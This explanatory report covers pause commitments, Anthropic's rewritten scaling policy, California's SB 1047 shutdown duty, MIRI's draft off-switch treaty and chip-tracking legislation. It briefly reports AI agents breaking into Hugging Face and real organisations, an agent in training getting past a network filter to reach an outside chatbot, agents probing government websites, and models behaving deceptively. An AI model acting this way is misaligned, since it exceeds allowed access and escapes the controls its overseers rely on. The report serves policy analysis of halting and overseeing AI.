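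Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic will still delay development in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. In April, Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause in any other circumstances where it thinks this appropriate, as it was before it had a policy.

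### Was it ever a promise to pause?

The argument over the rewrite was largely about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR had wanted to push companies to develop safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

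A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they described it as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger advised pause campaigners to get their conditions written into these policies. Another reader compared that advice with a later interview in which Karnofsky said of such a promise, "That was never the intent." The same reader pointed out that Anthropic's first policy had explicitly said that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from Anthropic's models acceptable.

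I think the critics have the better case about the 2023 text. Karnofsky's account fits the 2024 version, with its wider escape clause, much better. METR had recommended flexibility from the start, but Anthropic's first policy allowed very little. Few people outside the company would have read the second version closely enough to notice that the promise had changed.

In a comment quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to support it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued what replaced the promise, which was regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including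 some it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals. But Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. They argued that if the real obstacle is that no company will stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum essay, asks readers to imagine the triggers they would have written in 2020. Those triggers would probably have included an AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and nobody stopped developing them. People can get used to a danger as they approach it, and a company that sets its own threshold can change it.

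### The pauses of summer 2026

Within six months of the rewrite, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

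OpenAI paused some of its work again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

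These pauses count against the idea that a frontier company will never stop unless its rivals do. They are weaker evidence that if-then commitments work, because they followed embarrassing incidents and Anthropic had already deleted its general promise to pause when it did so. Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of such a policy, and events that summer didn't clearly prove him wrong. The pauses of known length lasted weeks, whereas the one he had worried about might have lasted years.

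OpenAI's handling of its Astra model came closer to the original mechanism. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and that it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The framework OpenAI had in 2024 would have barred it from continuing to develop a model that was still critical after safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so OpenAI can argue that its safeguards had lowered the risk, but the company again decided for itself whether they were good enough.

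The if-then commitments were easy to obtain for the reason Hubinger gave, which is that companies wouldn't have to make sacrifices until later. Anthropic kept the most demanding one when that meant building classifiers and tightening security, then withdrew it when it might have meant stopping for years. The episode shows that a company's signature on a conditional halt is poor evidence that it would accept one. It doesn't show that preparing for a halt is pointless, because Anthropic's main excuse was that rivals would carry on, and verification and binding rules are supposed to solve that problem. Anthropic now says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe, and whether the proof is adequate.

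## California's shutdown requirement in SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have written part of the companies' conditional promises into California law. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. It would not have paused any AI development, and as far as anyone knew, no existing model was large enough to be covered. Even so, Silicon Valley objected loudly enough to draw national attention to the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. This resistance is evidence against the view that preparing for a halt is politically easy. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

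### What a developer had to be able to stop

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the finished model and any derivatives (copies and modified versions), as long as the developer controlled them. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of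 the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify.

The developer would also have decided when to use the switch. The bill would have required it to write a safety protocol describing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued over violations and sought an injunction, so a judge might have ordered a shutdown, but the bill gave no official the power to order one directly.

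The bill's one outright ban was on using or releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban exempted training and testing, so a company could have kept training a model it wasn't allowed to release. This makes the bill weaker on this point than Anthropic's 2023 policy.

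The bill also required cloud companies and anyone else running a very large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and be able to shut off the machines they were using. This seems closer to a way of enforcing a halt than the developers' duty, because it would work even if the developer refused to cooperate. The fines were small, though, at up to $50,000 for a cluster operator's first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

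In the June version of the bill, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would also have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. This was the closest the bill came to planning for a government-ordered halt. The legislature dropped the division before the final vote. Opponents who criticized it mostly objected to its power to change the compute thresholds.

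### The problem of downloaded models

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can't switch off downloaded copies, so a strict shutdown duty might have made it illegal to release such a model.

The 16 April 2024 draft of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody or control of "a person". It did not specify which person, so the definition could be read broadly to include everyone who had downloaded the model. A developer could avoid the shutdown requirement only by determining before training that the model would have no hazardous capabilities.

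Early in June Wiener exempted models that people obtain under a standard licence that the developer doesn't negotiate or grant case by case. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes this change to the worry that only closed models could comply. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret. On 18 June the Assembly's privacy committee replaced it with a version that applied only to derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff said a company could build a kill switch into the hardware that trained or ran a model. They wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

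The words "controlled by a developer" still applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. In an August letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the shutdown duty therefore reached every covered model, whoever controlled it. Taken alone, the line supported this reading, but the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were already outside the duty. The legislature still added the same words for covered models.

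These changes addressed the strongest objection to the shutdown requirement by limiting what a shutdown had to cover. Under the final text, a company could release its model's weights and comply fully with the requirement, yet be unable to stop anyone who had downloaded the weights from using them.

### Objections to the switch itself

Some opponents did attack the shutdown duty directly. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded, said lawmakers should first work out how a "shutdown switch" could function for open models. The group wrote in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill "seems intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". These opponents portrayed a requirement to be able to shut models down as a stop to development.

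The statement attacked an early draft, in which the shutdown requirement covered all derivative models. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) carried the same argument, in almost the same words, on 19 August. Two months earlier, the committee had limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. Some of the opposition was therefore to a broader requirement that was no longer in the bill.

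CalChamber's complaints were better informed. At the June hearing, CalChamber lobbyist Ronak Daylami listed full shutdown among the bill's "impossible pre-training requirements" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). She accepted that amendments had clarified the requirement's scope, but said it still had no limiting principle, so a developer might have to shut down uses of a model that weren't dangerous. The bill only required developers to be able to do that, and the final text also required them to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Her objection still has some force, because a business that depends on a model has reason to worry if its developer can turn off every use at once.

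A witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company made that point as a customer, saying that small firms build on large models and can't safely do so if somebody else's misuse might lead to a shutdown. The witness admitted that the bill would not cover the company's own model.

Andreessen Horowitz gave the "kill switch" one of the seven main headings in its letter. It argued that developers would have to build one into every model, since they couldn't know before training whether a model would be covered. This argument is weak because coverage depended on the number of computing operations used in training and their cost, which developers normally estimate before spending $100 million. The firm also argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. This concern is more serious, but how serious depends on the switch's design. A company that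 runs a model on its own servers can already stop it by shutting them down, and the bill didn't require anything more complicated.

### Objections to everything else

The letter's other six headings had little to do with shutdowns. They covered the compute thresholds, criminal penalties for false certificates, new civil liability, harm to California's economy, vague definitions and the treatment of open-source developers. The liability section mentioned the switch once, though, warning that startups could lose access to a model if the attorney general had it shut down.

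Critics repeatedly raised liability. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out that the developer of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In April, CalChamber (2024) had complained that developers would have to build in a shutdown capability and might also be held liable for downstream uses they couldn't control. Narrowing the shutdown duty solved the shutdown problem for developers of open models, but the ban on releasing a dangerous model still required them to consider what others might do with it.

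In a letter to Wiener, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) objected that holding the original developer liable for misuse would discourage companies from sharing advanced models with smaller companies. They also thought the bill dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Critics had made the same complaint about the 2023 pause letter. Among academics, Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI lobbied politicians against the bill, and Yann LeCun argued for open research.

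Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but worried that the bill would hurt innovation, particularly in open source. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, another Meta executive complained about standards that did not exist and rules that would differ from state to state. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted federal rules. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter had not criticised a single provision, according to a summary of his press release on Longterm Wiki.

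Wiener told the June hearing that the fundamental objection "really boils down to the liability piece". He argued that the companies could hardly claim safety testing was impossible, since several of them had just promised in Seoul to do it. Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, estimated that such tests took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of a $100 million training run.

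Wiener also said the new liability was much narrower than developers' existing liability, because only the attorney general could sue under the bill, while anyone harmed can already try to sue for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts block many negligence claims, so the bill would add real exposure. Wiener had an interest in playing down objections to the rest of his bill, but the Seoul comparison supports him. OpenAI and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May, yet that summer they opposed the bill, which would have required them to be able to stop a model and let the state sue them.

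### Supporters, votes and the veto

The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it too, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

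Support from companies that would have had to comply is more informative. Anthropic had asked for changes, and in August it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who by then owned the frontier AI company xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and Musk signed it before he announced xAI.

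The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The lobbying is the most likely reason Senate opposition grew, since the amendments had weakened the bill and given senators fewer reasons to object.

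Both sides cited polls. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) claims that the public overwhelmingly supported the bill, and polls commissioned by supporters did find large majorities in favour. CalChamber commissioned a poll that described the bill in much more hostile terms and found more people against it than for it. These polls covered a package of rules, so they provide little evidence of what Californians thought of a shutdown duty on its own.

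Newsom (2024) didn't mention the shutdown duty in his veto message. He mainly objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might well be justified if it was based on evidence.

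These reasons don't fit together perfectly. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is a broader law. Newsom's complaint about basic uses also resembles Daylami's complaint about shutting down harmless ones, so he may have disliked the shutdown requirement without saying so. He may also have had other reasons, as he was under pressure from an industry he praised at length in the same message. CalChamber thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

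### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, and Wiener tried again with SB 53. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so it still regulated models by their size, which Newsom had criticised. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers and keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster.

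SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models. It also left out the requirement that cloud companies be able to cut off customers, the compulsory outside audits, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

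Companies received SB 53 much more warmly than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and after Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed its compatibility with future federal rules. Two trade groups that had fought SB 1047, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53 as well.

### How much of the fight was about the switch

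The shutdown duty probably accounts for a fairly small part of the opposition to SB 1047. It mattered most to people who develop or use open models. The Assembly committee called it a source of "constant consternation" to them, and they had good reason to worry about the early drafts. But the campaign against the bill continued after the June amendments narrowed the duty, which is hard to explain if the duty was the main grievance. Liability, the thresholds and the ban on dangerous releases affected more companies, and sooner.

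The switch is harder to separate from the penalties. Daylami told the committee that the bill's duties and its liability provisions "go hand in hand", and she was right. A duty to build an off switch has little effect if nobody can punish a company for failing to build one, and companies will fight the punishment even when they could accept the switch. Advocates who want a shutdown capability that works should expect some of the opposition that SB 1047 faced, even if they drop the rest of the bill.

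Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the release ban and the largest fines at the same time, so SB 53's success doesn't show that dropping the shutdown requirement was decisive. SB 1047 still did better than the 2023 call for a pause, since it won large majorities in two chambers and the qualified support of a frontier company. California never voted on the shutdown requirement alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced in Congress in July 2026, is much closer to a bill with only that requirement.

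## The international off switch proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to stop its own models. MIRI's researchers want governments to be able to stop every developer's models, in every country with enough chips to matter. They present this as easier to ask for than a pause, but critics reply that a switch this broad already amounts to most of a pause. MIRI has published a draft treaty that lists the switch's parts, so we can check which ones governments would have to build before anyone decided to halt.

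### From a US capability to a draft treaty

MIRI began in 2000 with technical research on AI safety and started shifting its attention to policy in mid-2023. Under a proposal posted on an online forum that year, the United States would acquire the capacity to stop dangerous AI development. In their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher called for a global off switch. It would allow a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries, to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment, for decades if necessary. The switch might allow different levels of restriction, since a government worried about terrorists may need to restrict less than one worried about an AI that nobody can control.

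Barnett and Scher say such a switch should be uncontroversial, but elsewhere in their agenda they call winning over key decision makers "the most difficult hurdle to building an Off Switch" and list as a research question what objections those people will raise. Both statements can be true, because nearly everyone might agree that humanity should be able to stop a dangerous technology while many still refuse to pay for the inspections or submit to them. In that case only the principle is uncontroversial, and the political fight would be about the inspections.

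Malo Bourgon was more guarded when he testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, soon after his colleagues had released the draft treaty. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, after remarking that branding is hard, he explained that the switch would let governments impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on the development, deployment and spread of the most powerful systems if they ever wanted to. "We certainly don't have the political will to do anything like that," he said, but he thought governments should build the option anyway. The member who prompted this answer had apparently read some of MIRI's work, which shows interest but not support. A new name also wouldn't solve the branding problem, because the switch would still be a means of imposing strenuous restrictions.

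Bourgon told the committee that the draft treaty had started to list the components of the off switch. According to MIRI, the draft dates from November 2025 and has fifteen articles. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a warning that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

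Under the draft treaty, the halt would begin when the treaty took effect, so the proposal is not really a switch. In a shorter conference version, MIRI's team argues against waiting to pause because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. In April 2026 MIRI called a global halt the only sufficient response, so critics who suspect that it wants one are right. Governments could still build the switch without using it.

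### What the draft treaty would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a hundredth of SB 1047's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models were already over the limit by then. Many of those models can be downloaded, so the treaty would let people keep using them but ban training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

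New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the training code used only permitted techniques. Smaller runs would not need approval.

To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. MIRI's team measures computing capacity in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move small ones into larger sites and submit a register of what each site held. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

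Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would then help show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onwards, largely bar their sale to countries outside the agreement, and restrict research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the treaty, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions.

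### Which parts have to come first

Barnett and Scher do not specify which parts of an off switch governments would have to develop well in advance. The table gives one answer, based on whether a halt could work on its first day without each part. It also covers the two weaker kinds of switch, a halt in one country and the shutdown of one model, using the same test.

| Component | Verified international halt | Halt in one country | Shutdown of one model |
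|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Before | Can follow the order | Not needed |
| Data-centre register | Before | Before, for the largest sites | Not needed |
| Monitoring of training | Before, unless all AI chips go off | Can follow the order | Not needed |
| Inspectors | Before | Can follow the order | Not needed |
| Verification between rivals | Before | Needed only for the halt to last | Not needed |
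| Legal authority | Before | Before | Before |
| Enforcement against outsiders | Export controls before, the rest later | Needed only for the halt to last | Not needed |
| Limits on research | Once a halt begins | Once a halt begins | Not needed |

Six of the eight parts needed for an international halt, and some of a seventh, have to exist beforehand. The count is crude because the parts differ greatly in cost, but a verified international pause would need the same eight, so the critics are mostly right about the machinery.

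People who want a pause button and people who want an off switch propose much the same mechanisms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, set out a design for a "Compute Pause Button". They took most of their eleven mechanisms from earlier MIRI research on verifying treaties. They compare hardware limits, chip tracking and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if you remove one.

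Verification between rivals would probably take longest to arrange. MIRI's team cites the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as a precedent for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty on and off for nine years. Under the draft AI treaty, a member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on routine monitoring and its own spies.

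Preparing for a halt includes deciding who has the legal authority to order one, and the draft treaty's rules would work differently if governments adopted them only as preparation. Under the treaty, a halt would already be in force and either country could veto permanently loosening its limits, so the halt would continue if they disagreed. If governments set up the same council without a halt, either country could use its veto to prevent one, and development would continue. A switch that works on demand would need a different rule, and each country would have to accept that others might be able to stop its AI industry against its wishes.

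They might also want to know how a halt would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when development could safely resume. The draft treaty has no end date, and a country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. A government that expects to be stuck in a halt has good reason to oppose preparing for one.

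Governments could most easily postpone enforcement against outsiders and limits on research. Sanctions, and the stronger measures MIRI's team would allow to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a rogue project, would make little sense while everyone was still free to train AI models. But governments would need export controls early, to stop chips from accumulating in countries that might refuse to join.

### How long a halt would take without a register

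Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all training above 10²⁴ operations. They have the laws and the inspectors but no chip inventory or data-centre register. Both act in good faith and finish the register in the 120 days that the draft treaty allows. Assume that one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a somewhat optimistic rate that is roughly the one behind the MIRI team's own estimates.

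Training at the largest sites could stop within days or weeks, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. MIRI's team suggests that governments deal with sites of more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and sites of more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. Smaller clusters might have until day 120. The team thinks clusters of 1,000 chips might be hard to find and those below 100 could be very hard to find.

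One of the smaller clusters, with 100 H100s, would cross the treaty's limit after about 116 days, just before the 120-day deadline. A cluster of 1,000 would take 12 days, and one of almost 10,000 would take little more than a day. Over the full 120 days, that largest cluster could perform about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 35 times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

So the halt would start quickly at the biggest companies, but nobody could be confident that it covered everyone until about four months after the announcement. If the register already existed, inspectors could go straight to the listed sites, and most of that delay would disappear.

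Four months may be optimistic, because MIRI's team thinks governments might have to build more data-centre space before they could move the small clusters. According to Finke, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. The small clusters would need much less space, but a few extra months of delay would not be surprising.

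If governments had a register of AI chips but no way to check what the chips were doing, they could still begin the halt immediately. They would have to cut the power to every AI chip they could not check, and few politicians would want to do that for long because it would also shut down the chatbots and other services running on those chips.

The MIRI team would eventually like chips to be monitored remotely through built-in mechanisms. Drawing on other researchers' estimates, the team expects these to take two to five years to develop, plus one or two more to fit to existing chips that governments already track. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect cruder measures within about a year, such as limits on the connections between chips, though these would be easier to get around. Until remote monitoring is ready, governments would need people on site where the chips are housed.

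### The two smaller switches

A government that wanted to halt frontier training only at home could do it with much less preparation. A few companies do most of this training, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. Officials could order those companies to stop, then use sales records and ordinary police powers to look for anyone else. Before the order, the government would mainly need a list of the largest sites and the legal power to act. Existing agencies could supply the inspectors afterwards.

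Getting that legal power could easily take longer than setting up a register. California's legislature spent more than six months on SB 1047, a much weaker measure, and then the governor vetoed it. A president might try to use existing emergency or trade powers instead. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that such powers can work fast, at least against one company.

A national halt is much harder to sustain than to start. In the conference version of the draft, MIRI's team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If the two countries began their chip registers only after the United States had stopped, the 120-day deadline would use up about four of MIRI's six months, leaving two for everything else, including any unsettled parts of the treaty. An American president who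 intended a national halt to lead to an international one would therefore still need much of the machinery for the international halt.

To shut down a single model, a government needs only the legal authority on MIRI's list, and the developer needs control of the servers that run the model. This doesn't require foreign inspections or a count of chips.

The critics are therefore right that preparing the international off switch needs most of what a pause needs. Their claim is only partly right about a national halt, because a government with a short list of sites and a good law could start one but not sustain it for long. The claim is wrong about a kill switch for a single model.

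### Monitoring without a halt

Governments could prepare even the international switch, which needs the same machinery as a pause, without pausing AI development. A government could know where every large cluster was and still let companies train whatever they liked. It might want this information for other reasons, such as catching chip smugglers or noticing that a terrorist group had rented a lot of computing power.

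The MIRI team's list of steps governments could take today fits this description well. It includes tracking chips, testing verification methods with satellite images, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and having AI companies share information with the government. None of these steps would stop a training run. Even together they fall well short of an off switch, so a politician could support them all without agreeing to one.

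The reply weakens as the monitoring approaches what the draft treaty requires. The owner of a cluster just over the 16-chip limit would have to keep it in a declared facility and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors their code and data and wait for two governments to sign off before training. Requiring permission to train restricts development, even if inspectors nearly always grant it. Governments could delay the permission requirement until a halt began, but companies would still have foreign inspectors in their data centres.

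Armies and intelligence agencies would probably object too. MIRI's team would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, but admits that other members might find this unfair.

Preparation postpones the largest drawbacks. The team concedes that its treaty would give up some benefits of better AI, cede the American technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and hurt industry and financial markets. The benefits and the lead would be lost only with the halt. The risk of leaks would begin with the first inspections, and companies would start paying for compliance at about the same time. Preparing stops nobody's work, but it would still give chip owners and AI companies reasons to oppose it.

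Governments could reduce the burden by choosing a higher limit. MIRI's team chose 16 chips partly because that many H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as an example of a first ceiling, which about 160 H100s would reach in two years. At SB 1047's limit of 10²⁶, the figure would be about 1,600, and many universities and small companies could stay off the register. But a higher limit would also weaken the switch. As far as anyone knew in 2024, no model had reached 10²⁶ operations, so a halt at that level would have let developers keep training larger models.

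An off switch also becomes less effective as advanced AI spreads. Barnett and Scher ask how widely advanced AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible, and how governments might prevent the open release of models that came near that point. A ban on such releases would affect developers immediately, so even keeping the option of a halt may require some restrictions now.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and single inventions can do more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. If the trend continued for three years without a halt, a register that began by covering clusters of 1,000 chips would have to include clusters of about 37 chips to guard against the same abilities.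 The team proposes restricting the research, which it admits is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

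## Location checks and remote disabling of AI chips

MIRI's off switch depends on governments knowing where the advanced chips are. Since 2025, a group in Congress has been trying to get the US government some of that information for a different reason, to keep American chips from reaching China. The response to their bill, the Chip Security Act, provides some evidence about whether national-security concerns can win support for tools that a halt would also need.

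### Finding a chip and stopping it

Location verification shows where a chip is. In one version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A reply that is too slow is a reason to investigate, but the chip keeps working until somebody finds it and unplugs it.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed AI chips that need a licence to operate, so whoever issued the licences could stop a training run by withholding them. According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of this technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all cutting-edge AI chips. Geofencing is a more limited control that lets a chip work only inside an approved area. It would disable a smuggled chip but would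 not stop a training run in an approved data centre.

### What the sponsors took out

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight lawmakers backed it. Four were Republicans and four were Democrats, including Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act fourteen months later.

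The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would also have had to finish a study of further mechanisms within a year of enactment, and later require any it found appropriate. The study had to cover "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing, which would help inspectors tell whether a cluster was training a new model. It also had to cover ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to remote disabling. A US lawmaker's proposal from around the same time went further and included boot restrictions on AI chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

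The sponsors softened the *Chip Security Act* two months later. A House draft dated 15 July 2025 added that nothing in the law directs the commerce secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Huizenga kept that clause in June 2026, when he offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) no longer mentions workload verification or modifying smuggled chips. It doesn't direct the secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. The secretary could accept periodic audits or written attestations instead of a signal from the chip.

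The clause prevents anyone from reading the law as an order to require kill switches, and it showed chipmakers that the sponsors were not asking for one. It doesn't forbid kill switches or change the secretary's other export-control powers.

Some people who want a pause would like a stricter bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that also advertises a PauseAI march, objects that the first deadline grew from 180 days to a year and that stronger mechanisms might now take about four years. She suspects industry pressure, though she says she has no legal experience. The bill would let the Commerce Department record every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. That is the argument for halt preparedness, but supporters in Congress give different reasons for the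 bill.

### A unanimous committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Drafts from before and after the vote contain the kill-switch clause, so the committee almost certainly approved it too.

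A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes one smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Cases like these are a simple reason to track chips, whether or not AI might become uncontrollable.

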